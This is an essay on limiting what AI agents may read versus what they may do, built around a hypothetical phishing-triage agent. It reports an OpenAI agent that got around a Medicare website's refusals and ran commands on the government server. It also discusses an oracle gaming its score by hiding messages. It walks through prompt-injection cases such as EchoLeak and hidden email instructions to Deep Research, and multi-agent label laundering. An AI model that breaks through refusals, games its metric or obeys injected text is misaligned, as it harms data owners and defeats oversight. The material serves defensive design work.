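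The same arithmetic applies to reads that have effects. Suppose checking a link reveals to the attacker that the address is in use, and the extra attacks cause an average loss of 15. The check is still worth making if someone can delete the message, because it saves 20. If nobody can, the check only adds the loss of 15. Low autonomy over action is then not automatically the cautious choice, because the agent's check causes harm and no one can use the result.

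Krale and colleagues define the value of a measurement as the average gain from knowing the true state when choosing the next action, minus the measurement's cost. In their example, an agent that doesn't look gets an average reward of 0.8 from its best guess, while one that looks gets 1 minus the cost. Looking is therefore worthwhile if the cost is at most 0.2. They also show how an earlier learning algorithm, AMRL-Q, gets this wrong. It updates its estimates for looking and not looking from the same outcome, but subtracts the cost only from looking. Looking therefore always seems worse, and the trained program stops doing it except in occasional random choices.

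Kirsh and Maglio point out that such calculations ignore how the decision-maker reasons. The classical method only compares expected results with and without a piece of information. This works for someone who visits another shop to compare camera prices, but not for a Tetris player who turns a shape on the screen because that is quicker than imagining it turned. A language model that reads a long message a second time may likewise notice something it missed, although the classical value of rereading is zero because the message contains no new facts.

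### The argument over tools and agents

The information an AI gathers is still valuable when a person makes every change. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for AI of this kind. He thought the institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI, had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent.

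His example of a tool is Google Maps, which compares routes, scores them by factors such as distance and traffic, and displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. *Tools versus agents* quotes his definitions, in which a tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, "based on existing data set D". The tool then summarises the calculation for a person, including what the action would lead to and which alternatives scored well, whereas the agent carries the action out.

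*Tools versus agents* illustrates the appeal of tool AI with an AI asked to prevent human suffering, which might produce one plan to kill everybody and another to cure all diseases. Under Karnofsky's definition, a tool would present the plans, and a person could reject the first. He argued that programmers can separate calculating from executing in most or all modern software, and that a very capable AI in tool mode could be "extraordinarily useful but far more safe".

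The words "existing data set" limit what this argument supports. Karnofsky's tool doesn't choose its data, so it has little autonomy over information and none over action. It resembles a phishing agent that receives reported messages and recommends what to do with them. The searching agent has more autonomy over information because it decides which mailboxes to open. Karnofsky gives a reason to leave deletions to humans, but his definition doesn't settle how freely an AI should look for information.

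The essayist Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, replies that people will prefer agents for two reasons, one of which is speed. If a human accounts for half the time a process takes, even an infinitely fast AI can only double the overall speed. For example, an administrator who takes ten seconds to approve each deletion would double the time needed by an agent that investigates in ten seconds, and would slow a faster agent by a larger factor.

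Gwern's other reason is that choosing what to look at is already a kind of action, and systems that can choose draw better conclusions. They can concentrate on the important part of an input, spend longer on hard questions and ask for the examples that would teach them most. On a simple problem, choosing examples can cut the number needed to reach an error rate of ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

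Suppose the phishing agent gives every message a suspicion score from 0 to 100, and all messages above some unknown score are malicious. The agent would need on the order of a hundred randomly chosen examples to locate that score to within one point. If it can choose which messages to examine, it can start with one that scored 50, then take one at 25 or 75 depending on the answer, and so on. Each check halves the remaining range, so seven are enough.

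Gwern also offers a short proof that agents can always do at least as well as tools, since an agent that chooses to take no actions is a tool. As he notes, this assumes the agent has enough data to learn when not to act. The proof is about performance, but Karnofsky's case for tools was largely about safety.

Gwern's argument is convincing for autonomy over information, but it supports autonomy over action less well because he uses "action" for both. Most of his examples, such as choosing data or computing for longer, don't require changing anyone's files or accounts. Even AlphaGo, a Go-playing program, improved by playing simulated games against itself. A robot arm learning to grip objects does need to move things, but the phishing agent is more like the other examples because it could gain most of these benefits by reading widely while an administrator approved its deletions.

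Two of Gwern's other points do weaken the idea of a tool without effects. Google Maps doesn't control traffic lights, but many drivers follow its directions, which changes the traffic it measures. He also cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's concern that an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, could make those questions easier to answer by changing the world. For example, a phishing agent trained only to predict which messages staff will report could improve its score by hiding the messages it was unsure about, if it had a way to do so.

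In 2025 Yoshua Bengio and colleagues proposed a "Scientist AI", which is closer to Karnofsky's tool. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use them to answer questions, with an explicit estimate of uncertainty. The system would have no goals of its own in the world, and it could serve as a check on other AIs that do act. It fits Karnofsky's definition most easily if people choose its data. If it also chose its own searches or experiments, its developers would face the problem of separate effects again.

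### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a statistics website for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme. According to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*, the agent's task was only to find information online about public spending on medicine, as part of an internal test.

The site refused some of the agent's requests, but the agent found a way around the refusals. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* reports that OpenAI said the agent had accessed aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company's review found no sign of access to patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, described the impact as "relatively minor".

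Most of the known harm came from the agent reading files that weren't public. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had deleted anything or kept a way to regain access. The government still had to take the site offline, investigate the breach and consider whether anyone had broken the law. A person could have looked up the published figures without causing any of this, so the harm depended on which files the agent read and how it reached them.

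Later documents indicate that the agent did more than read. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* draws on nearly 100 pages of messages that the government released on 23 November. They include details of OpenAI's notification, which stated that the agent had made the server carry out instructions, and had created a small test file and read it back. The agent did all this to gather information, so Kirsh and Maglio's definition would count it as epistemic, but it also changed a government server. A rule requiring approval for changes would have helped only if the harness recognised the agent's requests as changes.

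Marles initially said that the agent's contact with three other government bodies, including the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, appeared "entirely normal". But according to the later documents, the agent had tried and failed to get non-public data from that institute before it turned to Medicare.

The breach took place early on 19 June, Australian time, and OpenAI notified the agency responsible for the site on 10 September, nearly twelve weeks later. Government systems hadn't detected it. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, wanted the investigation to find out why. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the breach might never have come to light without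 the company's email. The agent copied the statistics, which left the originals in place. If it had deleted them, the next researcher to visit the site would probably have noticed.

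## How does what an agent reads limit what it can safely be allowed to do?

An agent that reads text from strangers can't safely have as much freedom to act as one that reads only trusted text, because whoever writes the text can influence what the agent does next. The risks of the two kinds of autonomy are therefore linked, even when each is set separately. The source of the text matters more than the amount. An agent could process a million readings from its company's own thermometers without giving outsiders any influence, while a single hostile email may be enough to misdirect it.

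### Why models follow instructions they find

A language model receives its instructions and its data as one stream of text. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual arrangement, in which the harness keeps a list of messages, labels each one as coming from the developer, the user, the model or a tool, and joins them into a single string whenever it calls the model. The labels are just more text for the model to interpret, so nothing forces it to obey some messages and treat others only as data.

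Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that models are useful because they follow instructions in ordinary language, but they follow them no matter who wrote them. Willison coined the term "prompt injection" after SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by passing the command and the data to the database separately. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate instructions from data.

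Developers can train a model to give less weight to instructions in tool results, which makes attacks less likely to succeed but doesn't rule them out. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) argues that general-purpose agents built on current language models are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees against these attacks. The paper compares the problem to image recognition, where researchers have studied pictures designed to fool models for over a decade without finding a full solution.

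An agent can't ignore every instruction in outside text either. Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond Instruction Override* that useful content may contain instructions the agent has to follow. If the security team emails a new procedure for handling fake invoices, the phishing agent should probably follow it, but an attacker can write an email that looks much the same.

Many companies sell filters that try to detect injected instructions. Willison is suspicious of claims that such a product catches 95% of attacks, because an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who sends 20 messages has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95²⁰) of succeeding at least once. With 100 messages, the chance is over 99%. Real attempts aren't independent, but an attacker who learns from failures may do better than these odds.

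### Permissions that are dangerous together

Nobody can reliably stop a model from following hostile instructions, so developers can instead limit what happens when it does. In June 2025 Willison described three abilities that together let an attacker steal data: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. An agent with all three can read an attacker's instruction, collect the private data and send it out, but removing any one of them prevents this attack.

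Access to a mailbox provides two of the three, because a mailbox holds private messages and anyone can send to it. An agent that reads mail therefore needs only a way to send data out to complete the combination. That could be a tool for sending email, but Willison also counts loading an image, requesting a web page or showing the user a link to click. He warns that people who connect tools from different suppliers can create the combination without noticing, and that a supplier can't fix it for them.

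In 2025 researchers at the security company Aim found this combination in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read an organisation's mail and documents. *EchoLeak* (2025) describes how an outsider's email could make Copilot put private data in a web address in its answer. The program displaying the answer then requested that address automatically, which sent the data out without the user clicking anything. Copilot only had to read and answer, so a rule requiring approval before it sent email would not have helped.

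According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft fixed the flaw and reported no known use of it against customers. The paper also describes a similar attack on users who had connected Gmail to ChatGPT's Deep Research, an agent that investigates questions online. An email contained hidden instructions for the agent to find sensitive messages and visit a web address that included their contents. The researchers who found the attack reported that it worked every time in repeated controlled tests.

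In October 2025 Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extended Willison's idea to cover damage as well as theft. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, an agent working without supervision should have no more than two of these three properties in a session:

- A: it can process untrustworthy inputs.
- B: it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- C: it can change things or communicate externally.

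An agent that needs all three should have a person approve its actions or have some other reliable check on them. A session lasts until the agent starts again with an empty conversation.

Four of the eight combinations of the three properties leave out untrustworthy inputs. A phishing agent has to read mail from untrusted senders to do its job, so only the other four are relevant.

| Properties | Version of the phishing agent | Within the rule? |
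|---|---|---|
| A | It gives a verdict on sample messages from a public collection and can't change anything. | Yes |
| A and B | The searching agent reads every mailbox, and a person approves every quarantine, deletion and notification. | Yes |
| A and C | The confined agent sees only reported messages and quarantines them on its own. | Yes, if it has no access to other mail or sensitive systems |
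| A, B and C | The agent searches every mailbox, then quarantines, deletes and notifies on its own. | No |

The rule permits two useful versions, the searching agent and the confined agent from the NASA profile. If an agent reads hostile mail, an administrator can let it search widely or act alone, but not both.

Applying the rule takes some judgement. An employee may report a genuine message that contains confidential information, which gives the confined agent some private data after all. Its quarantine tool could also count as access to a sensitive system if it can quarantine any message on the mail server. Limiting the tool to the reported message makes the agent fit the rule much better.

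The searching agent fits only if it can't communicate freely, so permission to open any link in a suspicious message would give it property C. Meta suggests that a travel assistant with access to private information be allowed to open only web addresses from trusted sources, not ones it has constructed itself. The searching agent could use the same restriction, but this would block the links it most needs to inspect, because those come from attackers.

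Switching between combinations can recover some of the lost usefulness. In Meta's example, an agent starts by using the internet without access to private data, then permanently loses outside communication before it enters internal systems. The phishing agent could inspect a reported link on the open web, lose its web access, and then search the mailboxes for similar messages. A hostile web page might still influence which messages the agent finds, but the agent could not send their contents to the attacker.

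Willison objects in *New prompt injection papers* to a diagram in which Meta marks the combination of untrusted input and the power to change things as safe. He argues that this pair can cause harm even without private data, and he is right. If the confined agent's tool accepted any message number, an attacker could get the agent to quarantine a string of genuine invoices without reading them. Meta itself warns that satisfying the rule isn't enough, and that agents still need least privilege, meaning only the access their task requires. It also acknowledges that a user may approve a warning blindly, which is a serious weakness for the searching agent because its protection depends entirely on the administrator's approvals.

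### Six ways to restrict an agent

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues start from a stricter principle. Once an agent has taken in untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any action with harmful side effects. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees:

- Action selector: the model translates a request into one of a few preset commands and never sees the results. An administrator could type "quarantine today's reported messages", but the model couldn't judge any of them.
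- Plan then execute: the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads anything untrusted. Hostile text can't add a call, but it can still change the details of one, such as the contents of an email.
- Map-reduce: a separate copy of the model examines each document and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no. Another part of the system combines the answers.
- Dual LLM: one model plans and uses tools but never sees untrusted text. A second model reads the text but has no tools.
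- Code then execute: the model writes a complete program for the task, and the program calls the tools and the reading model.
- Context minimisation: the system removes text from the conversation once it is no longer needed. This helps mainly when the user's own request may contain an attack.

Map-reduce suits the phishing agent. Each copy reads one message and judges whether it is phishing, and ordinary software quarantines every message that is flagged. A hostile message can at worst get itself misclassified. Similarly, in Beurer-Kellner and colleagues' example of an agent that collects invoices, a malicious file can only get itself treated as an invoice.

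The design can no longer connect messages, because each copy sees only one. Five emails may each look harmless, but an odd phrase they share may reveal a campaign against the payroll department. The copies could return a few fixed details, such as the sender's domain and the company it claims to represent, for ordinary software to compare. But someone has to decide in advance which details matter, and an attacker can vary something else.

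Restricting feedback is meant to prevent harmful actions, but it also reduces autonomy over information. In one of the paper's ten case studies, an agent answers questions from a database. If the model never sees the query results, hostile text in the database can't influence it, but it also can't judge whether the results are sufficient or whether to run another query. Similarly, a phishing agent can't follow up on leads in content it isn't allowed to see.

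Beurer-Kellner and colleagues use these case studies to argue for the designs and report no benchmark scores. Their reasoning about which route each design blocks is persuasive, but it doesn't show how often agents built this way would complete their work.

### CaMeL and the fixed plan

Google DeepMind's CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, turns the code-then-execute design into a working system. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, explain how it handles a request:

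1. A "privileged" model reads the user's request and writes a plan as a short program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. When the program needs something from untrusted text, the interpreter passes the text to a "quarantined" model that has no tools.
4. The interpreter stores the answer with a tag that records where it came from and who may read it. The privileged model never sees the answer.
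5. Before each tool call, a policy inspects the tags and allows or refuses the call.

In one CaMeL example, the program reads the messages in a chat channel, has the quarantined model find Bob's email address in them, and sends Bob the text "Meeting at 3pm". Someone who posts a hostile message in the channel can't add a step to the program, but they might still get the quarantined model to return the wrong address. This is why CaMeL needs the tags as well as the fixed plan. A policy that refused any address from the channel would stop the attack, but it would also stop the agent from using Bob's real address if it appeared only there.

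The phishing agent's plan could be a program that asks the quarantined model whether each reported message is phishing and quarantines the message if the answer is yes. A message telling the agent to delete the security team's warnings would not affect them, because the program has no step for deleting anything. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the general guarantee that untrusted data can determine which of a program's existing branches runs but can't create a new one.

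CaMeL's approach is harder to reconcile with the searching agent, which chooses what to read next based on what it has just read. A program can include leads that its author expects, such as searching every mailbox for the sender of a confirmed phishing message, but not a lead that nobody thought of before reading the message. CaMeL therefore lets the agent read a lot of hostile text but gives it less freedom to decide where to look.

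Estimates of how much CaMeL reduces an agent's usefulness differ widely. Peters-Gill and colleagues report that on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, CaMeL was much more secure than several simpler defences and reduced usefulness comparatively little. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) found a larger reduction on its own test cases, which were generated to cover more kinds of attack.

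| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Usefulness score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.5% | Not given here |
| CaMeL | 2.5% | 27.5% |
| DeBERTa | 7.5% | 40% |
| PromptArmor | 7.5% | 90% |

CaMeL let the fewest attacks through, but PromptArmor was more than three times as useful. All the percentages are multiples of 2.5, which would fit 40 test cases, so CaMeL may have let through only two fewer attacks than PromptArmor. On a selection of older cases, no attack succeeded even without a defence, which the paper attributes to its use of a recent model. A perfect score on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a new agent is safe.

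CaMeL's critics have also found weaknesses in how it checks plans. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) argues that even a restricted form of Python keeps features that make programs hard to analyse in advance, which weakens any guarantee about where information can flow. Nikolaou and colleagues object that CaMeL checks one tool call at a time while the program runs, so an agent may do a long investigation before a policy refuses the last step. CaMeL also has no natural way to enforce a rule about the whole job, such as requiring the agent to close every incident ticket it opens.

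Their extension, CaMeLoT, checks the plan before any tool runs. It maps every path the program could take and searches for one that breaks a rule. For the phishing agent, a rule might require an administrator's approval before any message is deleted. If CaMeLoT finds a path that skips the approval, it describes the path to the privileged model, which tries to repair the plan. The map simplifies loops, so CaMeLoT may reject some safe plans. It also can't verify that the quarantined model will judge a message correctly.

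### Following one message through a labelled system

FIDES, the Microsoft system that Costa and colleagues designed, attaches information-flow labels to data. Each label records whether the data is trusted and who may read it. The labels determine which actions remain available as the agent works, without requiring a complete plan at the start.

When the agent combines data, the label on the result keeps the restrictions of every source. Anything the agent derives from both trusted and untrusted data counts as untrusted. If Ana and Ben may read one document, and Ben and Chloe may read another, only Ben may read a summary of both.

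For an action with serious consequences, the basic policy is:

label of the tool choice ⊔ labels of all the details = trusted

The symbol ⊔ means "take the least trusted of these". A request to delete a message passes only if both the model's decision to delete and the message's number came from trusted data. A separate confidentiality policy lets the agent send data only to people who are already allowed to read it.

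Suppose an employee reports message 812, and the administrator asks the agent to quarantine it if it is phishing. The message contains a hidden instruction to delete every warning from the security team. FIDES could handle it as follows:

1. The administrator's request is trusted, so the conversation starts out trusted.
2. The agent fetches the message. The company's server assigned the number 812, so the number is trusted. A stranger wrote the body, so the body is untrusted.
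3. Adding the body to the conversation would make the conversation untrusted. FIDES stores the body in a variable instead and shows the planning model only the variable's name.
4. The planning model asks a separate model with no tools whether the variable contains phishing. FIDES allows only "yes" or "no" as an answer and labels the answer as untrusted but limited to those two values.
5. The planning model looks at the answer, which is "yes", and asks to quarantine message 812.
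6. FIDES checks the labels. The company has decided that an untrusted yes-or-no answer is good enough for a quarantine, so the call goes ahead.

The hidden instruction reached only the model that had no tools. If the planning model had opened the whole body, it might have followed the instruction and tried to delete the warnings. By then the conversation would have contained unrestricted untrusted text, so FIDES would have blocked the deletion. It would also have blocked the legitimate quarantine, because the labels don't identify which action the attacker wanted.

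An attacker can still try to make the separate model answer "no". A single yes-or-no answer can convey little of an instruction, but many answers together can convey more. Ten answers have 1,024 possible combinations, yet their combined label still describes them as yes-or-no data. A careful policy would therefore limit how many questions the agent can ask about one message before a person must approve an action.

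The confidentiality label also doesn't cover everything an attacker could learn. Costa and colleagues guarantee that the agent won't directly send data to the wrong people, but someone who can see which tools it calls may infer information from the sequence. If the agent notifies the finance team only when a message mentions a planned takeover, anyone who sees that call can infer that a message mentioned one.

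### How much usefulness the labels cost

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo's 97 user tasks and 36 attack goals, mostly with GPT-4o, using a type of attack in which the attacker knows the agent's tools. Without policy checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES. The result for FIDES was close to that of an agent that discards unnecessary tools before it starts, against which 20 attacks succeeded.

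With the checks on, no attack violated the policies, even for the ordinary agent. AgentDojo's automatic scoring counted three attacks on FIDES as successes, but the researchers reclassified them after inspecting them. The security therefore comes from the policy checks. Hiding text in variables lets the agent do more of its work while the checks are on.

The table shows the percentage of tasks each agent completed with GPT-4o when not under attack. The averages weight the four environments equally.

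| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 | 84.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 | 41.9 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 | 50.0 |

The paper's main result is that FIDES completes 8% more tasks than a basic agent that also has the policy checks. But its completion rate is about 34 percentage points lower than that of an ordinary agent without the checks. A company that currently runs an unprotected agent would notice this larger difference.

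With better models, the restrictions prevent fewer tasks from being completed. With o1, an OpenAI model designed for reasoning, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks instead of 41%, and its average lead over the ordinary agent with checks grew to 16 points. With the checks off, FIDES with o1 was only 6.3 points behind the ordinary agent, so a capable model can work with the variables fairly well. Both models are now old, and newer ones may do better.

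Some of the loss will remain however good the model is. Costa and colleagues separate tasks by whether the sequence of tool calls depends on the data. The sequence is fixed when an agent forwards the three latest emails, but it depends on the data when the agent carries out whatever instructions an email contains. Only 5% of the office tasks were data-dependent, compared with about 44% of the banking tasks and 43% of the Slack tasks. Many banking tasks required the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, which the policy should prevent when an outsider could have written the file.

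An agent that only sorts reported messages would lose little by this measure, since it makes the same kind of decision each time. A searching agent would lose more if its policy also restricted reading, because each message can change where it should look next. After its conversation becomes untrusted, an administrator could let it keep reading and block it only from making changes or communicating with the outside. This would preserve most of its autonomy over information, but it could then act only through a person or in a fresh session.

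The test results also depend on unusually convenient labels, because the researchers marked a field as untrusted if at least one of AgentDojo's attacks used it. A real administrator doesn't know in advance which fields attackers will use, and could leave an opening for attacks by marking too few or block more legitimate work by marking too many. The tests also left out the restricted yes-or-no answers, so they don't show how well agents would work with the approach in the message 812 example.

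### Attacks that get past the fixed plan and the labels

A label is useful only while it stays with the data. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection. One coordinated the work, one read a database of job applicants, and one sent messages. The user asked the system to send a summary to a colleague on Slack, but a record in the database contained an instruction to email the data to an outsider.

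The agent that read the database treated the record as untrusted, and so did the coordinator. But the coordinator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated everything in the request as a trusted instruction from its user and sent the applicants' data to the outsider. An administrator who splits the phishing agent into one agent that investigates and another that quarantines could create the same problem, even if each agent is safe alone.

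To fix this, the researchers send instructions and data between agents through separate channels and keep the labels on the data. In their tests across five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the separate channels. The separate channels made the agents less useful, but only modestly so for the strongest models. The 0.2% rate suggests that few of the attacks in the benchmark exploited the handover, so it is weak evidence of how well an attacker who knew about this weakness would do.

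Labels also can't show whether a statement is true. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attack doesn't need to contain an instruction. They define prompt injection by authority, so outside text is an attack if it is meant to influence a decision that its source has no right to make. In one of their examples, a shop's records show that a customer is owed a refund of $899.99, but the customer's evidence cites a false policy that would raise it to $1,074.99. The agent does its assigned job with the right tool but pays the wrong amount.

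The study tested five models on 90 purpose-built cases of this kind. A defence that detects and removes injections reduced the success rate of attacks that state the attacker's goal to 2.4%. With the same defence, 9.5% of attacks that gave a false interpretation of something the agent saw succeeded, as did 12.1% of those that made a false claim about the current situation. A defence that checks tool calls against a policy made hardly any difference, as 15.4% of attacks succeeded with it and 17.0% succeeded without a defence.

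For the phishing agent, the equivalent is a message that claims the security team has already checked it and found it harmless. CaMeL and FIDES can prevent this claim from triggering a deletion, but the model that reads the message may rely on the claim and answer that the message isn't phishing. In each of Zhang and colleagues' cases, the user's request specifies which source settles the disputed decision. An administrator can do the same by telling the agent to treat a message as approved only if it appears in the security team's own records, and by having ordinary software check those records.

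## How do current agents let people set the two separately?

Current products let people set autonomy over information and autonomy over action separately, but they offer far more choices for action. In the programming agents Claude Code and Codex, the standard modes all let the agent read ordinary local files without asking, and differ in what it may change. To limit what the agent can read, a user or administrator usually has to write extra rules.

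Claude Code and Codex work on a programmer's files, Google's Chrome agent works on websites, and Snowflake's agents work on a company's databases. The boundary between reading and acting therefore differs from product to product.

### Claude Code's permission modes

Anthropic's Claude Code has a permission mode that determines what it can do without asking. A user can switch modes during a session with a keystroke. *Choose a permission mode* listed six modes as of 23 September 2026.

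| Mode | What runs without asking |
|---|---|
| Manual | Reading only |
| Accept edits | Reading, editing files and common file commands |
| Plan | Reading, plus commands that a second model approves if auto mode is available |
| Auto | Everything, subject to background checks by a second model |
| Don't ask | Only what needs no approval in Manual mode or what the user approved in advance |
| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, without checks |

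Switching Claude Code from Manual to accept edits gives the agent more autonomy over action and leaves its autonomy over information unchanged. In Manual mode, it can read local files without approval, but it normally asks before it accesses the network, so looking something up online can need approval.

Despite its name, "accept edits" mode also lets Claude move and delete files inside its working folder. Zeltser's matrix would give writing and deleting separate levels. Auto mode is stricter about deletion, since its second model blocks commands that would irreversibly destroy files from before the session.

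Plan mode comes closest to giving Claude high autonomy over information and none over action. Claude reads files, runs commands to explore the project and writes a plan, but it can't edit the project's code until the user approves the plan. The user can approve it and switch to auto mode, approve it and review each edit, or ask for a better plan.

One approval can therefore cover many changes. If the phishing agent worked this way, it would investigate every mailbox and present a plan to delete 40 messages. An administrator who approved the plan and chose auto mode would not see 40 separate requests. This saves time, but all the scrutiny happens before the agent changes anything, when no one can yet see a mistake in carrying out the plan.

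Plan mode does not block edits in every session. According to Anthropic's documentation of 24 November 2026, when the user has made bypass mode available in a terminal session, Claude still has instructions not to edit, but any edit it attempts goes through without a prompt.

### How auto mode treats reads and edits

Auto mode replaces most questions to the user with checks by a second model. It handles each action in a fixed order:

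1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can allow an action, forbid it or require a question. A few dangerous actions need further review even if a rule allows them.
2. It approves reading, and edits inside the working folder, without consulting the second model. The exceptions are edits to protected files, such as Claude Code's own settings, and the first read outside the working folder.
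3. The second model reviews nearly everything else, mainly shell commands (text commands that can run any program on the computer) and network requests.
4. If the second model blocks an action, Claude learns the reason and can try another approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

Step 2 treats edits in the working folder the same way as reading, so the boundary depends on where an action happens as well as what kind of action it is. This is reasonable for a programming project, because programmers usually keep earlier versions of their files and can compare them afterwards. It would be less reasonable for a folder containing the only copy of someone's accounts.

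The question about the first read outside the working folder is a rare example of an approval gate for information. The user can allow that read only, allow all such reads from then on, refuse once, or block them permanently. A permanent block applies to the agent's file tools in every later session and every mode. But either lasting answer covers everything outside the folder. A user who chooses "always allow" so that Claude can read a shared code library also lets it read unrelated files, such as tax returns. The question doesn't appear in background sessions or non-interactive runs, where such reads go ahead unless someone has already blocked them.

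Users can set finer rules. Teaching slides from UT Austin suggest a starting configuration that lets the agent read and search freely but denies it access to login keys and any folder named "secrets". Deny rules apply in every mode, even bypass. A user can also require the agent to ask before each use of the reading tool, which would put reading at level 2 on Zeltser's matrix. Few programmers are likely to want this, since an agent may open dozens of files before its first edit.

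The second model also limits some information gathering. By default it allows read-only web requests, but it blocks access to places an organisation has listed as holding sensitive data.

Until August 2026, new sessions started in Manual mode. Anthropic then made auto mode the default for Pro, Max and Team subscribers, and by 24 November it was the built-in default for interactive terminal sessions on every plan. Sessions run from a script still start in Manual mode, as do those of organisations using Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law. Users can choose another default, and administrators can set one for the whole organisation or remove auto and bypass modes altogether. A project's settings file can't start a session in either of those modes, so programmers who download someone else's project don't take on its author's choice of a riskier mode.

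### Codex's two settings

OpenAI's Codex has two main settings. The sandbox mode determines what Codex can technically do, such as where it can write and whether its commands can use the network, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as it stood on 7 June 2026. The approval policy determines when Codex must ask first. The UT Austin slides call these settings "two orthogonal knobs".

Each setting has three main values, which gives nine combinations. The "workspace" is the current folder plus some temporary ones.

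| | Untrusted: asks before commands not known to be safe reads | On request: asks before going beyond the sandbox | Never asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Read-only** | Reads files and asks before almost anything else | Reads files and asks before editing, running commands or using the network | Can only read |
| **Workspace-write** | Reads and edits, but asks before running untrusted commands | Reads, edits and runs commands in the workspace, and asks before editing elsewhere or using the network | Works within the workspace and can't leave it |
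| **Full access** | Can reach anything, but asks before commands that might change something | Can reach anything, so little remains to ask about | Can do anything without asking |

OpenAI documents seven of these combinations. The entries for full access with the first two approval policies follow from its definitions of the settings. OpenAI also offers a "granular" policy that still shows the user some kinds of approval requests and automatically refuses others.

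These settings separate permission from approval rather than information from action. All nine combinations in the table let Codex read files without asking, so none restricts reading while leaving action free. Read-only mode with "on request" lets Codex read freely and act under supervision, like the searching phishing agent. Read-only mode with "never" also lets it read freely but gives it no way to change files, so it can run unattended.

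Codex has a separate setting for web search, which can be cached, live or disabled. By default, Codex searches an index that OpenAI maintains, so it receives a stored copy of a page instead of contacting the site. OpenAI still advises users to treat the results as untrusted. Commands that Codex runs have no network access by default, which removes the most obvious way for an agent misled by a hostile page to send out private files.

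Users can still change both kinds of autonomy when they mean to change only one. When a user gives Codex full access so it can edit anything, web search also switches from cached to live results unless the user sets it otherwise, which exposes the agent to more outside text.

For connected apps, Codex uses each tool's description to decide when to ask for approval. It can ask when the description lists side effects, and it always asks when the description marks the tool as destructive, even if it also marks the tool as read-only. This is a sensible way to resolve the contradiction, but a developer who forgets to mark deletion as destructive in a mail tool weakens the safeguard for everyone who installs it.

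A third setting determines who answers Codex's questions. They go to the user by default, but the user can send eligible ones to a reviewing agent. OpenAI says that, internally, it turns this reviewer on, forbids full access, takes web pages only from its cache and requires approval for unfamiliar web domains. Its own staff therefore use Codex with tighter limits on outside information than the product requires.

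### Rules for each file

Codex's newer permission profiles, which OpenAI's *Permissions* described as a beta feature on 2 July 2026, control reading much more precisely. A user can mark each file or folder as "read", "write" or "deny". A more specific rule overrides a broader one, and "deny" takes precedence if two rules apply to the same path. Separate rules allow or block individual web domains.

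A custom profile with no file rules also reverses the usual default by restricting access to files, so the user has to grant read access deliberately. A company can define the profiles and let employees choose only from an approved list.

An administrator can use profiles to set up the confined phishing agent. Suppose a company exports its mail to a folder on a server, with reported messages in a subfolder. The administrator could deny access to the main folder, allow writing in the subfolder and set the approval policy to "never". The agent would then sort reported messages on its own but couldn't open any other mail. For the searching agent, the administrator would mark the main folder as "read" and require approval for changes.

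But these rules don't allow write-only access, because "write" always includes "read". An agent that moves dangerous messages to a quarantine folder needs write access to that folder, so it can also read everything already there, which may include genuine messages it quarantined by mistake.

### Chrome's two sets of websites

Programming agents mostly read the user's own files, but a browser agent reads pages written by strangers, often while the user is logged in to a bank or mailbox. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes a design that gives Google's agent two lists of "origins" (roughly, individual websites) for each task. The agent may read content from sites on the first list, and may read, click and type on sites on the second.

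In one of Parker's examples, an agent collects ingredients from a recipe site and fills a shopping cart on another site. The agent only has to read the recipe site, but it has to both read and act on the shopping site. A component that Parker calls a gating function determines which sites are relevant to the task, without reading untrusted page content. If an advertisement from an unrelated site appears on the recipe page, the browser doesn't pass it to the model.

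The lists are also meant to limit where information can go. The agent may pass on data it has read, but only to sites on the second list. When the model writes a web address itself, Chrome allows only known public addresses, to prevent data from leaking through the address.

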